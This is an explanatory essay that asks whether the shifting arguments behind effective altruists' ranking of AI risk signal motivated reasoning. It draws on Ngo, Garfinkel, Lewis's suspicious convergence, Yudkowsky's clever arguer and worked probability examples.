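# Does it count against AI risk prioritization that its arguments changed and its conclusion did not?

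## What is the charge against AI risk prioritization?

Effective altruism is a movement of people who try to work out, using evidence and argument, how to do the most good with their money and careers. Since the mid-2010s, many of them have ranked catastrophe from artificial intelligence at or near the top of the world's problems. Their case for this has changed since the philosopher Nick Bostrom set out an early version in his book *Superintelligence* (2014), and some members have wondered whether the change should worry them. One of them, Richard Ngo, wrote in January 2019 that if a field keeps its conclusions while its reasons change, "that's a warning sign for motivated cognition". Motivated cognition, or motivated reasoning, is reasoning driven by the wish to reach a certain conclusion rather than to find out what is true.

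In *Disentangling arguments for the importance of AI safety*, a post written after a conference on beneficial AI, Richard Ngo warned that the spread of arguments for AI safety's importance was weak evidence against their quality. He had supposed that people in the field shared one worry and described it from different sides. What he heard at the conference persuaded him that they had at least six separate arguments, and that a person could accept any one of them while rejecting the rest. Ngo worked in the field himself, having joined the AI company DeepMind as a research engineer three months before the post, after a summer internship in AI safety at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute (The Org, *Richard Ngo*). He later moved to OpenAI and designed AGI Safety Fundamentals, a course on the subject (Filan 2022, *First Principles of AGI Safety with Richard Ngo*).

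Ben Garfinkel, a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, had already raised the charge in *How sure are we about this AI stuff?* (2018), a talk to a London conference of effective altruists. He called the pattern "justification drift" and compared it to a car's check engine light. He said it had happened to him. He was first worried about accidents with extremely capable systems, but by 2018 he gave relatively more weight to the chance that AI would destabilise relations between states. He thought this change of emphasis might have been sensible, but that it was still a warning sign. In the interview *Ben Garfinkel on scrutinising classic AI risk arguments*, presented by the institute, he supports the field's continued expansion, but he would want the arguments much better analysed before he urged people to leave other good work for it.

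Ngo's remark has practical importance because effective altruists move money and people on the strength of such arguments. *How are resources in effective altruism allocated across issues?* (2021), by the career-advice non-profit 80,000 Hours, roughly estimates that $40 million, a tenth of the movement's funding, went to AI risk in 2019, and that AI risk accounted for 18% of the work of the movement's most engaged members. Coefficient Giving's *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* reports that the grantmaker, formerly called Open Philanthropy, committed $168 million to technical AI safety, security and the training of newcomers in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, and expects to pass $1 billion in 2026. These figures cover one funder and the 2019 estimate covers the whole movement, so they aren't directly comparable, but spending has clearly grown a great deal.

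People in effective altruism have also changed their priorities. In Rethink Priorities' *EA Survey 2019*, 42% of respondents had switched causes since joining, and 54% of those had moved towards the long-term future and the risks to it.

AI risk prioritization also depends more on argument than work elsewhere in the movement does. A charity that distributes malaria nets can count deaths, but Garfinkel pointed out that people trying to influence the distant future get very weak feedback. He added that sceptical AI researchers seldom read the arguments closely and explained in writing where they went wrong. If effective altruists had made a mistake about AI, nothing outside their own discussions was sure to correct it.

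### What the ranking says

Cause prioritization means ranking problems by how much good extra money or work on each would do. In 80,000 Hours' *How to choose which world problem to focus on* the ranking depends on three factors:

- Scale: how many people a problem affects, how badly, and for how long.
- Neglectedness: how little money and work the problem already gets. Early efforts take the easiest opportunities, so if two problems are equally large and one gets ten times the resources, progress on that one is roughly ten times harder.
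- Tractability, or solvability: how much of the problem extra effort would remove.

The factors roughly multiply. If one problem is ten times larger than another and they are equal on the other two factors, an extra year's work on the larger one does ten times as much good.

AI owes much of its priority to the first factor, scale. An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of permanently losing most of humanity's future value, and for anyone who thinks future generations matter, such a loss would be far larger than almost any other. On neglectedness, 80,000 Hours estimates that fewer than 10,000 people worldwide work on reducing the risks. Tractability is harder to establish. Garfinkel asked his audience to imagine an Englishman in 1780 who wanted the industrial revolution to go well. The stakes were enormous, but it is not clear that he could have done anything that would still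 be doing good today.

The charge is against the claim that AI risk should come first, which is different from the claim that AI is dangerous. Someone could fully accept the danger and still think the next million dollars would do more good elsewhere.

The multiplication also complicates the charge. Effective Altruism Concepts' *80,000 Hours focus area recommendations* reports that 80,000 Hours scored ten problems in 2016. AI risk scored highest, at over a thousand times more promising than health in developing countries, which scored lowest. Suppose someone who accepted those scores then lost faith in one of the arguments and cut the estimated scale of AI risk to a tenth. AI risk would still come out more than a hundred times ahead of health in developing countries, so this person could give up a good argument and keep the two in the same order without reasoning badly. But the same cut would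 put AI risk below a problem that had been rated half as promising, and someone who still ranked AI risk above that problem would need to explain why.

### The four premises

Ngo's sentence compresses an argument. Spelled out, it has four premises, the last of which also draws the consequence:

1. The reasons for putting AI risk first have changed.
2. The conclusion that AI risk should come first has not.
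3. This pattern is more likely if the conclusion was fixed in advance than if it followed the evidence.
4. So the conclusion deserves less confidence than it would if the pattern were absent.

A critic can dispute each of these premises without disputing the others. Premises 1 and 2 are historical. Against premise 1, someone might hold that the newer arguments were there from the start, or that they restate the old one; Ngo thought that most of his six arguments originated from the earliest or built on it. His evidence also doesn't quite support the premise, which says that later reasons replaced earlier ones. He found people giving different reasons at one conference, and they could have done so without any of them ever having changed their minds. Garfinkel's evidence supports the premise better, since it includes his own change of emphasis and his conversations with technical researchers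 who had once worried about a sudden explosion of machine intelligence and now had arguments that did not depend on one.

People may be too quick to accept Premise 2, which looks the easiest to grant. Someone who says "AI risk should come first" may believe that AI will probably kill everyone, or that a neglected problem deserves a few hundred more researchers. If people used to believe the first and now believe the second, their conclusion has changed even though they still use the same words.

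The charge depends mostly on premise 3, but honest inquirers change their reasons too. Ngo made this point by comparing AI safety to a hypothetical movement against nuclear weapons in the 1930s or early 1940s, before anyone had built one. He credits the comparison to the researcher Beth Barnes. Some members might have feared deliberate use, and others an accidental detonation, a chain reaction far larger than the designers intended, or the destabilising of politics at home and abroad. Their motives would have been as mixed as those of AI safety researchers in 2019, and their overall concern would have been sound.

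The comparison shows that a conclusion can be true even when the reasons given for it are a jumble. It does less to refute premise 3, because Ngo chose a case in which everyone now knows that the worry was justified. Presumably some campaigners have also given one reason after another for a fear that came to nothing. To assess the premise, we would need to know how often the pattern occurs in each kind of case, and one well-chosen example cannot establish that.

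Premise 4 depends on the assumption that conclusions fixed in advance are less likely to be true than conclusions that follow the evidence. That is surely true as a rule. But someone who settles on a conclusion for a bad reason can still be right, and how much confidence should fall depends on how often that happens.

A similar complaint is easy to confuse with this one. In *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) object that critics of their work offer no standard argument to answer. They also say that Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the founders of the field, and his colleague Nate Soares have responded to each awkward piece of evidence by declaring that it was compatible with their theory all along. Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu have a stake in the dispute, because they founded Mechanize, an AI company whose critics say its work will destroy the world. Their complaint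 is that nothing could count against the theory, whereas Ngo's warning applies to people who accept that something counts against an argument and give it up, but keep the conclusion. It is hard to make both complaints about the same people and the same argument, since nobody gives up an argument because of evidence they insist is compatible with it.

### Reasons given and causes of belief

The charge concerns why people believe something, which can differ from the argument they give when asked. A woman may trust a vaccine because her doctor recommended it, but explain to a friend how it trains the immune system. If the friend shows that she has the biology wrong, she will look for a better explanation and go on trusting the vaccine. She has done nothing improper by keeping her conclusion when her stated reason changed, because her belief was always based on her doctor's advice, which was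 a good reason to trust the vaccine.

Something like this could be true of AI risk. Garfinkel found that people working on AI safety gave somewhat different reasons for thinking the area very important, and he believed that many of their arguments existed only in private conversation or in their heads. If so, a change in the published arguments may be weak evidence that the reasons people rely on have changed.

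The causes of the belief could also be worse than the stated reasons for it. Garfinkel listed some candidates: AI is more fun to talk about than most charitable causes, it is a surprising and slightly contrarian answer to the question of what matters most, and by 2018 an interest in it had become part of the movement's culture. None of these bears on whether AI is dangerous, but they could all keep the belief in place after the arguments for it had weakened.

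Showing that a belief has a bad cause does not refute an argument for it. If someone accepts a proof because her friends admire it, the proof is no less valid, and anyone who can check every step can ignore her motives. But hardly anyone can check the arguments about AI risk this way, because they involve guesses about machines that do not exist. Readers have to rely partly on other people's judgement about which considerations are important and which objections have been answered, so they can use evidence that a wish has biased that judgement.

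### Odds and likelihood ratios

Premise 3 compares two probabilities, and there is a standard way to say what such a comparison is worth. It uses odds. The odds of a claim are the probability that it is true set against the probability that it is false, so a probability of 20% corresponds to odds of 1 to 4. To go back from odds of *a* to *b*, divide *a* by *a* + *b*. When an observation comes in, the rule is:

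new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is how many times more probable the observation is if the claim is true than if it is false.

Suppose a mechanic tells a driver that she needs a new clutch because the old one slips on hills. They drive up a hill together and nothing slips. He agrees that the clutch is fine on hills, but says she still needs a new one because the pedal is noisy. She begins to suspect that he had decided to sell her a clutch before he looked at the car.

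Suppose she thinks 20 in every 100 mechanics would do that, and suppose 60% of those mechanics end up switching reasons while sticking to the same repair. Suppose 20% of honest mechanics do it as well, because a worn clutch has several symptoms and a person can name the wrong one first. The pattern is then three times as likely from a dishonest mechanic as from an honest one, which is a likelihood ratio of 3. Out of 100 mechanics, 12 of the 20 dishonest ones and 16 of the 80 honest ones show the pattern, so seeing it raises her suspicion from 20% to 12 in 28, or about 43%.

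The answer depends heavily on how often honest mechanics switch reasons in this way. If half of them do, the ratio drops to 1.2 and her suspicion rises only to 23%, so the switch is a weak sign of dishonesty. If honest and dishonest mechanics switch equally often, the ratio is 1 and she has learned nothing about his motives. If dishonest mechanics tended to repeat one sales pitch whatever the customer found, the ratio could even fall below 1, and the switch would count in his favour. A defender of AI risk prioritization who rejects premise 3 is saying that the ratio is 1 or less. Ngo, who called the evidence weak, thought the ratio was a little more than 1. He and Wei Dai, an early writer on AI safety, argued over this in the comments on his post.

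The driver still has to decide whether to replace the clutch. Suppose honest mechanics are right about a clutch 80% of the time, and those who decided beforehand are right 30% of the time, because some clutches are worn. Before the mechanic switched reasons, she should have been 70% confident that hers needed replacing. The likelihood ratio of 3 triples the odds that he was dishonest, which should lower her confidence to about 59%, provided that an honest mechanic who has corrected himself is as reliable as one who never had to.

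## When is it suspicious that one option wins by two different standards?

The driver's suspicion of her mechanic depended on a guess about how often honest mechanics switch reasons. When one option wins by two different standards, simple statistics can replace part of the guesswork. Gregory Lewis's *Beware surprising and suspicious convergence* (2016) opens with a conversation in which Oliver has just argued that donating to the opera is the best way to promote the arts. When Eleanor says she mainly cares about human welfare, Oliver answers that donating to the opera is best for that too.

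Lewis, a doctor and effective altruist, called it a suspicious convergence when someone already committed to an option claims that it is best by two different standards. Eleanor needs to work out how unlikely it is that the opera really is best by both standards, and whether Oliver's attachment to the opera explains his claim better than the facts do.

### Why the two winners usually differ

Charities can be plotted as dots on a chart, with those that do more for the arts further to the right and those that do more for human welfare higher up. If the two standards are unrelated, the dots form a shapeless cloud, and the charity furthest to the right could be at any height. Lewis called this no convergence. If the standards agree perfectly, the dots lie on a straight line and the same charity must win by both, which he called strong convergence. Most real cases are in between. In weak convergence,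 the dots form a tilted ellipse, as they would for people's running speed and throwing distance, since fit people tend to be better at both. He thought the main causes in effective altruism were related in this way, because what is good for the global poor is, broadly, good for the far future.

Under weak convergence, learning that the opera is best for the arts should raise Eleanor's estimate of what it does for welfare. The opera is still unlikely to be best for welfare, partly because of trade-offs. In the general population, people who run well also tend to throw well, but elite athletes train for one at the expense of the other. Charities can specialise in the same way.

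The two standards can also have different winners by chance. If human welfare depends on more than artistic value, then among the many charities that are very good for the arts but not the best, one will probably do well enough on the other things to overtake the opera on welfare. Lewis's earlier essay *Why the tails come apart* (2015) explained this with the shape of the ellipse, which is rounded at the top right, so its rightmost point is a little below its highest point.

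Lewis listed three features that make it less surprising for one option to win by two standards. The first is a small number of options. If the only alternative to the opera is punching people in the face, the opera will win by most standards. The second is a close correlation between the two standards, as between performance in the 100 metres and the 200 metres. The third, which he credited to Owen Cotton-Barratt, is a heavy-tailed distribution, in which a few options are far ahead of the rest.

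Heavy tails make it less suspicious that one charity wins by both standards only if the extreme values are in a factor the standards share. Suppose a charity's score by each standard is a shared factor multiplied by a factor specific to that standard, which ranges from 1 to 10. A charity with a shared factor of 1,000 will beat rivals whose shared factors are 10 or less, whichever standard Eleanor uses. If the extreme values were in the specific factors instead, different charities would usually win by the two standards.

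### How often one option wins twice

The simplest case has two options and two standards, with scores that follow the normal, bell-shaped distribution. Write *r* for the correlation between the standards, which is 0 if they are unrelated and 1 if they agree perfectly. The probability that the same option wins both is

1/2 + arcsin(*r*)/π

The chance that the same option wins by both standards is 50% when *r* is 0, 67% when *r* is 0.5 and 86% when *r* is 0.9. The standards can be drawn as two arrows from one point, separated by an angle whose cosine is *r*. The difference between the options, A minus B, is a third arrow pointing in a random direction. A wins by a standard if this third arrow is within 90 degrees of that standard's arrow, and otherwise B wins. The probability that the standards pick different winners is therefore the angle between them divided by 180 degrees. When the correlation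 is 0.5, the angle is 60 degrees, so the winners differ one time in three.

If there are *n* options and the standards are unrelated, the option that wins by the first standard has a 1 in *n* chance of winning by the second, so the same option is less likely to win by both when there are more options. No simple exact formula is known for correlated standards, but Gwern's *Calculating The Gaussian Expected Maximum* gives results from simulations.

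| Options | Same winner, *r* = 0 | Same winner, *r* = 0.25 | Correlation needed for a 50% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 58% | 0 |
| 5 | 20% | 30% | 0.66 |
| 10 | 10% | 18% | 0.78 |
| 20 | 5% | 11% | 0.85 |

With 100 options, the two standards must have a correlation of 0.91 for an even chance that one option wins by both. Gwern cites a 1960 result by the statistician Masaaki Sibuya, which implies that for any correlation below 1, the chance of a double winner falls toward zero as the number of options grows. It falls more slowly than 1 in *n*, the chance by luck among *n* options. At a correlation of 0.25, a double winner is 1.8 times as likely as by luck among ten options, and 2.2 times as likely among twenty.

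We can put these figures into the odds rule. Suppose Eleanor thinks there is a 20% chance that Oliver is biased, and a 90% chance that a biased Oliver would say the opera is best for welfare as well. Suppose also that an unbiased Oliver would judge accurately. With ten charities and a correlation of 0.25, an unbiased Oliver would say it 18% of the time, so the likelihood ratio is 5 and her suspicion should rise to 56%. With only two charities and a correlation of 0.5, he would say it 67% of the time, and her suspicion should rise only to 25%. His remark can therefore be strong evidence of bias or hardly any, depending on how many alternatives there were and how closely the standards are related.

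### What follows if Oliver is biased

Lewis thought that if Oliver is biased, Eleanor should discount his arguments, even though the bias does not refute them. He compared Oliver to a friendly Christian apologist making the case for God. The apologist has probably slanted the evidence, so a listener who finds the case persuasive should be less persuaded than if someone neutral had presented it.

Lewis also thought that Eleanor should usually keep talking to Oliver. She might be wrong about his bias, and his reasons might contain something useful even if he picked them for a bad motive. Accusing him of bias is less promising because he can easily accuse her in return. Lewis suggested supporting the accusation with evidence about populations, such as whether people who came across the opera before they thought about welfare make Oliver's claim more often.

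In a comment on the essay, the head of Giving What We Can, which encourages people to donate to effective charities, said she was very uncertain which cause was best. But people assumed from her job that she would argue for prioritising global poverty, and conference organisers asked her to do so on a panel. A listener could have mistaken her assigned position for a sincere claim of convergence. She admitted, though, that people who keep defending one view may come to believe it.

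### Beliefs that fail to spread

Lewis gave a second sign of bias, which Eleanor can look for in herself. When someone changes her mind about something important, the beliefs that depend on it should normally change too, which is called belief propagation. Someone newly convinced that the far future matters enormously would normally reconsider her career and donations. If she keeps both and finds new reasons why they were right all along, she should be suspicious.

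His examples came from effective altruism:

- People who chose a career before they joined the movement often stay in it, then explain why it is the best one for them.
- Supporters of animal welfare charities, and supporters of global poverty charities, accept that the far future matters most and then conclude that their own charities are the best way to improve it.
- Enthusiasts for cryonics (freezing the dead in the hope of reviving them) or for anti-ageing research say that it is also among the best uses of charitable money.
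- Vegans say that their diet is best for animals, the environment, health and taste.

Lewis was most suspicious of where the arguments stop. A supporter of global poverty work points out that it has some benefits for the far future, adds that direct work on the far future is very speculative, and stops there. But the effects of poverty work on the far future are speculative too, and the supporter hasn't shown that they are less so. Nor has he compared poverty work with other indirect ways to benefit the far future. Almost everyone who thought poverty work was the best indirect way was already committed to it.

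We can also check which charities people recommend within each cause. If animal charities are valuable mainly because they improve the far future, the money should go to those that improve it most, and these probably won't be the ones that help the most animals now. Yet Lewis found that people usually kept recommending the same charities.

He admitted that he had made such arguments for global poverty, and he doubted that his decision to stay in medicine followed the evidence. But he could find no good examples among far-future causes, which include AI risk. He thought this reflected either his own bias or a selection effect, in which such esoteric causes had so far attracted unusually well-informed people.

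### When the two standards share a cause

A defender can answer the charge of suspicious convergence by showing that the advantages share a cause. Quillette's *The Convergent Case for Veganism* (2018) does this in reply to Lewis's vegan example. It concedes that a diet with every advantage sounds suspicious, but argues that several of the advantages follow from the inefficiency of raising animals for food. Animals use most of what they eat to grow bones, keep warm and run a brain, so farmers get about one calorie of animal food for every ten calories of feed. This inefficiency makes animal products worse for the environment and more expensive, and it comes with suffering because the animals are sentient.

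This is a good defence because it gives a reason anyone can check for thinking the correlation is high. But it covers only the standards that the shared cause affects. We can infer very little from the inefficiency of cattle about what tastes good or which diet is healthiest, and those were the parts of the claim Lewis found hardest to believe.

Quillette also argues that a choice between a plant-based and an animal-based diet is more like a coin toss than a roll of a die. That is true, but choosing between two broad categories gives a less precise conclusion. When the same article asks how plant-based a diet should be, it accepts that oysters and mussels, which show hardly any more sign of sentience than plants, might be fine to eat and supply useful nutrients. In a reply to a commenter, Lewis accepted that a large class of diets is more likely than a single diet to repeatedly rank first,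 but he still found it odd that vegan diets, a minority of possible diets, should do so by four different standards. He did not object to the view that veganism was best for animals, usually better for health and the environment, and worse for taste.

Another critic thinks effective altruists put far too much weight on Lewis's essay, because good causes often have several large benefits. Some of the best climate charities seem to be among the best charities for air pollution, and growing meat from cells could help both animals and the climate. An effective altruist who works on climate replied that these benefits overlap, but the best option for one isn't the best for the other. Switching from coal to gas cuts air pollution about fifteenfold but only roughly halves carbon emissions, and removing sulphur from diesel makes the air much cleaner but does little for the climate. Someone who wants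 to spare animals would probably replace chicken first, because so many chickens suffer, while someone worried about the climate would replace beef.

The critic then agreed that the best option for one goal is unlikely to be the best for another, and defended a narrower claim. If all direct work on a goal is highly speculative, as the critic thinks far-future work is, then a proven success at something related may be the better choice. Lewis had allowed for this. Someone picking a relay team should normally test running speed and ignore throwing distance, but if the stopwatch were bad enough, throwing distance might be the better guide. So they disagree about how unreliable direct estimates of far-future work are, and statistics on how often one option wins by two standards can't settle that.

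### How well AI risk fits

Oliver applies two standards at the same time. The charge against AI risk prioritization is about reasons that people gave at different times. Often the standard, how much good extra money or work would do, has stayed the same, and the argument that work on AI risk does well by it has changed.

Sometimes the standard does change, and then Lewis's test applies directly. Suppose someone puts AI first for the sake of the vast number of people who could live in the future, then adopts a person-affecting view, on which creating happy people has little or no value. If she still puts AI first, now for the sake of people already alive, she has made Oliver's move. Lewis's *The person-affecting value of existential risk reduction* (2018) estimated the value of reducing existential risk in general on this view. He assumed that the risk of extinction over the century was 1%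 and that $1 billion a year would cut it by a hundredth. Counting only the years of life that people now alive would lose, he got an average cost of about $9,200 per year saved. That is better value than much of the health care in rich countries, but worse than the best global health charities. He wrote that "we should be suspicious" if reducing existential risk had turned out to be the best buy on this view too.

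One reader of that estimate did think AI risk could win by both standards. If AI has a 1 in 10 chance of killing everyone within 50 years, and $1 billion of research would cut that risk by a hundredth, then the research saves lives at about $125 each, against $3,000 or more for a leading malaria charity. The reader thought these figures somewhat optimistic but still preferred AI. The two standards agree here for an obvious reason, which is that a high enough chance of imminent extinction is terrible for present and future people alike. The doubt is then all about the 10% and the hundredth, and someone already committed to AI work could easily overestimate both.

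Gavin Leech's *Existential risk as common cause* (2018) extends the reasoning to almost any goal. Someone who cares only about art should want to prevent extinction, because nobody enjoys art after it, and the same goes for friendship, knowledge or justice. Leech admits that such convergence "is often suspicious" when people are trying to persuade themselves or others. The argument easily shows that preventing extinction is good by many standards, but showing that it is best by those standards also requires that extinction be fairly likely and fairly soon, and that people be able to do something about it.

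When people keep the standard and change the factual argument, we can try treating the old and new arguments as Lewis's two standards. There are few candidates, since 80,000 Hours scored ten problems in 2016. The two arguments probably also share the premise that AI will transform the world at least as much as the industrial revolution did. Anyone who accepts that premise will expect AI to rank highly whether the danger comes from a machine with badly specified goals or from a war between states. With ten candidates and a correlation of 0.78, AI would keep first place half the time, so we shouldn't be surprised if it did.

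But this comparison is flawed, because Eleanor gives every charity a new score when she changes the standard from the arts to welfare, while someone who gives up an argument about AI changes AI's score but not those of malaria or pandemics. If AI's lead was large enough, it would stay on top without that argument, so its staying there isn't suspicious in itself. It becomes suspicious if AI's lead depended on the old argument and a new one about strong enough to replace it appeared soon after.

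Lewis's check inside each cause works better here, because it doesn't depend on the size of AI's lead. If someone used to fear a badly designed superintelligence and now mainly fears AI destabilising relations between states, as Garfinkel did, we would expect her to want more work on diplomacy and less on the design of machines. If she kept recommending the same projects, her new view would not have changed her recommendations, which is the problem that worried Lewis.

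### Independent routes to one result

Scientists often trust a result more when different methods converge on it. In the early twentieth century the physicist Jean Perrin argued that atoms and molecules were real because thirteen different procedures gave the same value for Avogadro's number, the number of molecules in a mole, which is a standard quantity of a substance. If there were no molecules to count, it would be extraordinary for such different methods to agree. Philosophers call this a robustness argument. A defender of AI risk prioritization might likewise say that a conclusion supported by several arguments is more secure than one that depends on a single argument.

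Castellani, in *Convergence strategies for theory assessment*, gives the usual conditions, which are that the routes start from really different places and are independent of one another. Even in Perrin's case, philosophers disagree about what the agreement proved. Nancy Cartwright and Bas van Fraassen, for example, criticised the step from "this would be a remarkable coincidence" to "so molecules exist". Castellani also discusses William Whewell, the nineteenth-century philosopher who thought a theory gained most support when it unexpectedly explained facts of a quite different kind. Lewis, by contrast, counts surprise against Oliver.

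They can both be right. A surprising agreement needs an explanation, which may be that the conclusion is true or that bias produced it. Perrin's procedures could each have given a different number, and he could not easily have made thirteen of them agree by wanting them to. But Oliver was almost certain to find some benefit of opera to human welfare once he went looking. A new argument for AI risk is more like Perrin's measurements if the person who found it might just as easily have concluded that AI was unimportant.

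Another difference is that Perrin could cite all thirteen results together, while someone who has replaced one argument with another can't count the first as separate support for the conclusion. Robustness is a better defence for people who hold several arguments at once, like the six that Ngo distinguished, but he thought most of those came from the earliest or built on it.

The more two arguments have in common, the less surprising it is that they agree, and the less their agreement supports the conclusion. Suppose two arguments for prioritizing AI risk each have a 40% chance of containing a fatal mistake. If the mistakes are independent, there is a 16% chance that both arguments fail. If the only possible mistake is in a premise they share, such as the claim that AI will transform the world, the chance that both fail is 40%, the same as the chance that either one fails alone.

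## What is wrong with fixing the conclusion before finding the reasons?

Oliver was attached to the opera before he had any reason to think it was good for human welfare. Nine years before Lewis's essay, Yudkowsky explained what is wrong with that order in *The Bottom Line* (2007), a short post about two sealed boxes at an auction, one containing a diamond and the other empty. Visible signs give imperfect evidence of which box has the diamond. For example, a box with a diamond is more likely than an empty one to have a blue stamp and less likely to be shiny.

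In Yudkowsky's example, a clever arguer offers his services to whichever box owner will pay more, and the owner of box B outbids the owner of box A. The arguer writes at the bottom of a sheet of paper that box B contains the diamond. He then writes above it that B has a blue stamp, that A is shiny, and that B is lighter than A, leaving out every sign that favours A.

Suppose the arguer writes "B" on the bottom line in 100 auctions, and box B contains the diamond in 55 of them because owners with promising boxes bid slightly more. Thinking of better arguments afterward won't change that number. If the owners know nothing about the signs, the number will be about 50, and the most we can learn from the bottom line is which owner paid more.

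Yudkowsky contrasts the arguer with a curious inquirer, who lists the signs on both boxes before writing that box B has an 85% chance of containing the diamond. If the boxes had looked different, she would have written a different number, so her conclusion is evidence about the boxes.

He meant this mainly as a warning about one's own thinking. A man whose brakes squeal may not want to pay for new ones, and may look for reasons to think the car is fine. His safety depends on the rule that led him to that conclusion, which was never to repair anything expensive, and not on the reasons he finds afterwards. A discussion on the forum LessWrong, *Against the Bottom Line*, mentions other rules he could have used, such as following the driver's manual, taking his mother's advice or consulting a Ouija board. If he followed the manual, he is probably safe, even if he later makes up silly reasons for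 doing so.

### What follows from a written bottom line

People often run together three complaints about someone who reasons like the clever arguer:

- His arguments are unsound.
- His conclusion is false.
- His having reached the conclusion is no evidence for it, beyond whatever made him choose it.

The auction supports only the last complaint. Box B has a blue stamp, and blue stamps are associated with diamonds. The diamond may well be in B, as it was in 55 of the 100 auctions. Yudkowsky adds that if the world's cleverest arguer points out that the sun is shining, it is probably still daytime. But the listener can't treat the arguer's verdict as she would the inquirer's, because the arguer would have given it whatever the boxes looked like.

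A decision made for a bad reason can also turn out well. In *My Best and Worst Mistake*, Yudkowsky recalls that he once believed there could be no simple mathematics of intelligence. He later thought this belief was badly wrong, but he didn't regret the neuroanatomy, cognitive psychology and evolutionary biology it had led him to study. He also warned readers not to be too impressed by his luck, because they would probably never have heard of him if his bad reasons had led him into a dead end.

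The last complaint does not make the arguments worthless as evidence. dkl9 (2023) rightly argues in *Clever arguers give weak evidence, not zero* that many false claims are hard to argue for convincingly, so a convincing argument is some evidence even if its author had made up his mind beforehand. Suppose that in 40 of the 100 auctions the arguer finds a strong case, and B has the diamond in 30 of those 40. In the other 60 he finds only a weak case, and B has the diamond in 25. The total is still 55, but a listener should be 75% confident in B after hearing a strong case and only 42% confident after hearing a weak one. She can use the strength of his case to judge where the diamond is, even though his arguments can't change where it is.

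### How to listen to a clever arguer

To do that, she has to allow for what he left out. In *What Evidence Filtered Evidence?*, Yudkowsky considers an arguer who must say only true things but needn't say everything he knows. Such an arguer supplies filtered evidence, selected for the side it supports. In Yudkowsky's example, a coin is biased to land on one side two times in three, and that side is equally likely to be heads or tails. Someone flips the coin ten times and reports that the fourth, sixth and ninth flips were heads. How likely is it that the coin favours heads?

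Yudkowsky's answer is that it could be almost anything, depending on how the speaker chose what to report:

- If he had decided in advance to report those three flips however they landed, the chance is 89%, because three heads are eight times as likely from a coin that favours heads.
- If he always picks out three heads when there are at least three to pick, the chance is 59%, because either coin will usually supply them.
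- If he names every head, the other seven flips were tails and the chance is 6%.

The same arithmetic applies to the boxes. Suppose there are ten independent signs, each of which points to the right box two times in three, and the listener knows the arguer will name every sign that favours B. If he names only four, the other six must favour A, and she should be 80% confident that the diamond is in A, even though everything he told her was true and favoured B.

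The listener learns that the arguer has run out of arguments only when he stops. In the comments on *What Evidence Filtered Evidence*, Yudkowsky described how her confidence should rise as the arguer speaks and then drop sharply when he says "Therefore". In the example with ten signs, her confidence in B should be 69% when he has named four and may name more, and 20% once she knows there are no more. Before he begins, she can't expect her confidence to rise or fall on average, a rule called conservation of expected evidence. Another commenter imagined lightning striking the arguer just after he had announced which box he favoured. The listener's confidence should then stay at almost exactly 50%, because he didn't stop for lack of arguments.

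A weak argument can reasonably push someone away from its conclusion. *Filtered data for a belief can rationally push you away* applies this to the backfire effect, in which people who hear an argument against their belief come to hold it more firmly. This can be rational if the argument was poor and they assume the speaker chose his best one, because the others are then probably worse.

All this requires the listener to know roughly how many signs there were and how well the arguer had searched. With AI risk, nobody has a list of ten signs. If an advocate makes a weak case, it may be the best one available, or he may just be bad at arguing.

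Courts deal with selectively presented evidence by hearing from an opposing arguer. Yudkowsky thought two opposed arguers were almost as good as one curious inquirer when the choice was between two boxes, but much less reliable on questions with many sides. Which problem to prioritize is a question with many sides, and Garfinkel complained that the debate about AI often lacked even a second arguer.

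Yudkowsky also warned against using the idea of filtered evidence to dismiss arguments one dislikes. Someone who is annoyed by an argument usually knows the subject already, including the best points on her own side. She has no reason to think the speaker is hiding more points in her favour, so she should give the argument its full weight. A sceptic who has followed the AI debate for years can't dismiss a new argument merely because an advocate made it.

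### Is the warning a fallacy?

The genetic fallacy is the mistake of rejecting a claim because of where it came from. The chemist August Kekulé said that the idea of benzene as a ring came to him while he was dozing and saw a snake seize its own tail, but nobody thinks this counts against the idea.

The warning doesn't commit the fallacy if it is limited to what the auction supports, which is a complaint about how much we can learn from someone's verdict and leaves open whether the verdict is true. But Kekulé's case shows that reaching a conclusion first is not always harmful. Chemists went on to test the ring against the compounds they could make from benzene, and the tests could have gone against it. Kekulé's ring was more like a guess that could be revised, whereas the clever arguer can't change his conclusion.

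In the follow-up post *Rationalization*, Yudkowsky (2007) discusses a scientist who has a pet hypothesis and looks for an experiment to prove it. He concedes that this kind of pride in a hypothesis drives science forward, but he thinks it would be better to design experiments out of curiosity, without knowing where they will lead.

A different objection comes from the philosopher Gilbert Harman, who argued in *Change in View* (1986) that people can't keep track of their reasons for most of what they believe, and would fill their minds with clutter if they tried. Most people who know that Canberra is the capital of Australia don't remember where they learned it. Harman thought people could reasonably keep such a belief until they came to believe that their reasons for it were no good. On this view, someone who was convinced about AI risk in 2015 and has forgotten the argument may keep the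 belief, and may give some newer reason when asked.

Harman's defence doesn't help someone who remembers what convinced her and now rejects it. The technical researchers Garfinkel spoke to could recall worrying about a sudden explosion of machine intelligence. If that worry was their original reason and they no longer accept it, their conclusion has to rest on the newer arguments.

Expert judgement raises a harder problem. Suppose an experienced nurse feels sure that a baby is ill. When the doctor asks why, she mentions its colour, which turns out to be normal. She made up the reason afterwards, but her judgement may still be excellent, because she has seen thousands of babies and found out which of them were ill. A reader of Yudkowsky's post similarly imagined Einstein reaching relativity by a process he didn't fully understand, then trying to reconstruct that process so that he could check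 it. Yudkowsky told another reader that an intuitive guess is "non-scientific but not non-rational".

This is a good objection to the claim that invented reasons discredit a belief. It is less useful to advocates of AI risk prioritization. The nurse's intuition deserves trust only because of her training, and nobody has been able to train their intuition about superintelligence by observing what happens to civilisations that build it.

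The psychologist Fiery Cushman went further in "Rationalization is rational" (2020). People often act from instinct, habit or social custom, and only afterwards work out which beliefs and desires would have made the action sensible, and then adopt them. Cushman thinks this is useful because instincts, habits and customs contain information from evolution, experience and earlier generations, and rationalizing puts it into a form people can reason with. Someone who avoids a berry because her family always has may decide that it is poisonous, and she may be right.

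Cushman's argument also implies that the reasons are only as good as the process that produced the behaviour. A custom of avoiding a berry may be reliable because people who ate it fell ill. The customs of effective altruists are a few years or decades old, and hardly any of those about the distant future have had a comparable test.

Schwitzgebel and Ellis (2016), in *Rationalization in Moral and Philosophical Thought*, define rationalization more narrowly. A person rationalizes when something with little bearing on whether a conclusion is justified, such as self-interest, makes her favour it and then biases how she looks for and assesses reasons. This definition excludes the nurse, because her long experience bears heavily on whether the baby is ill.

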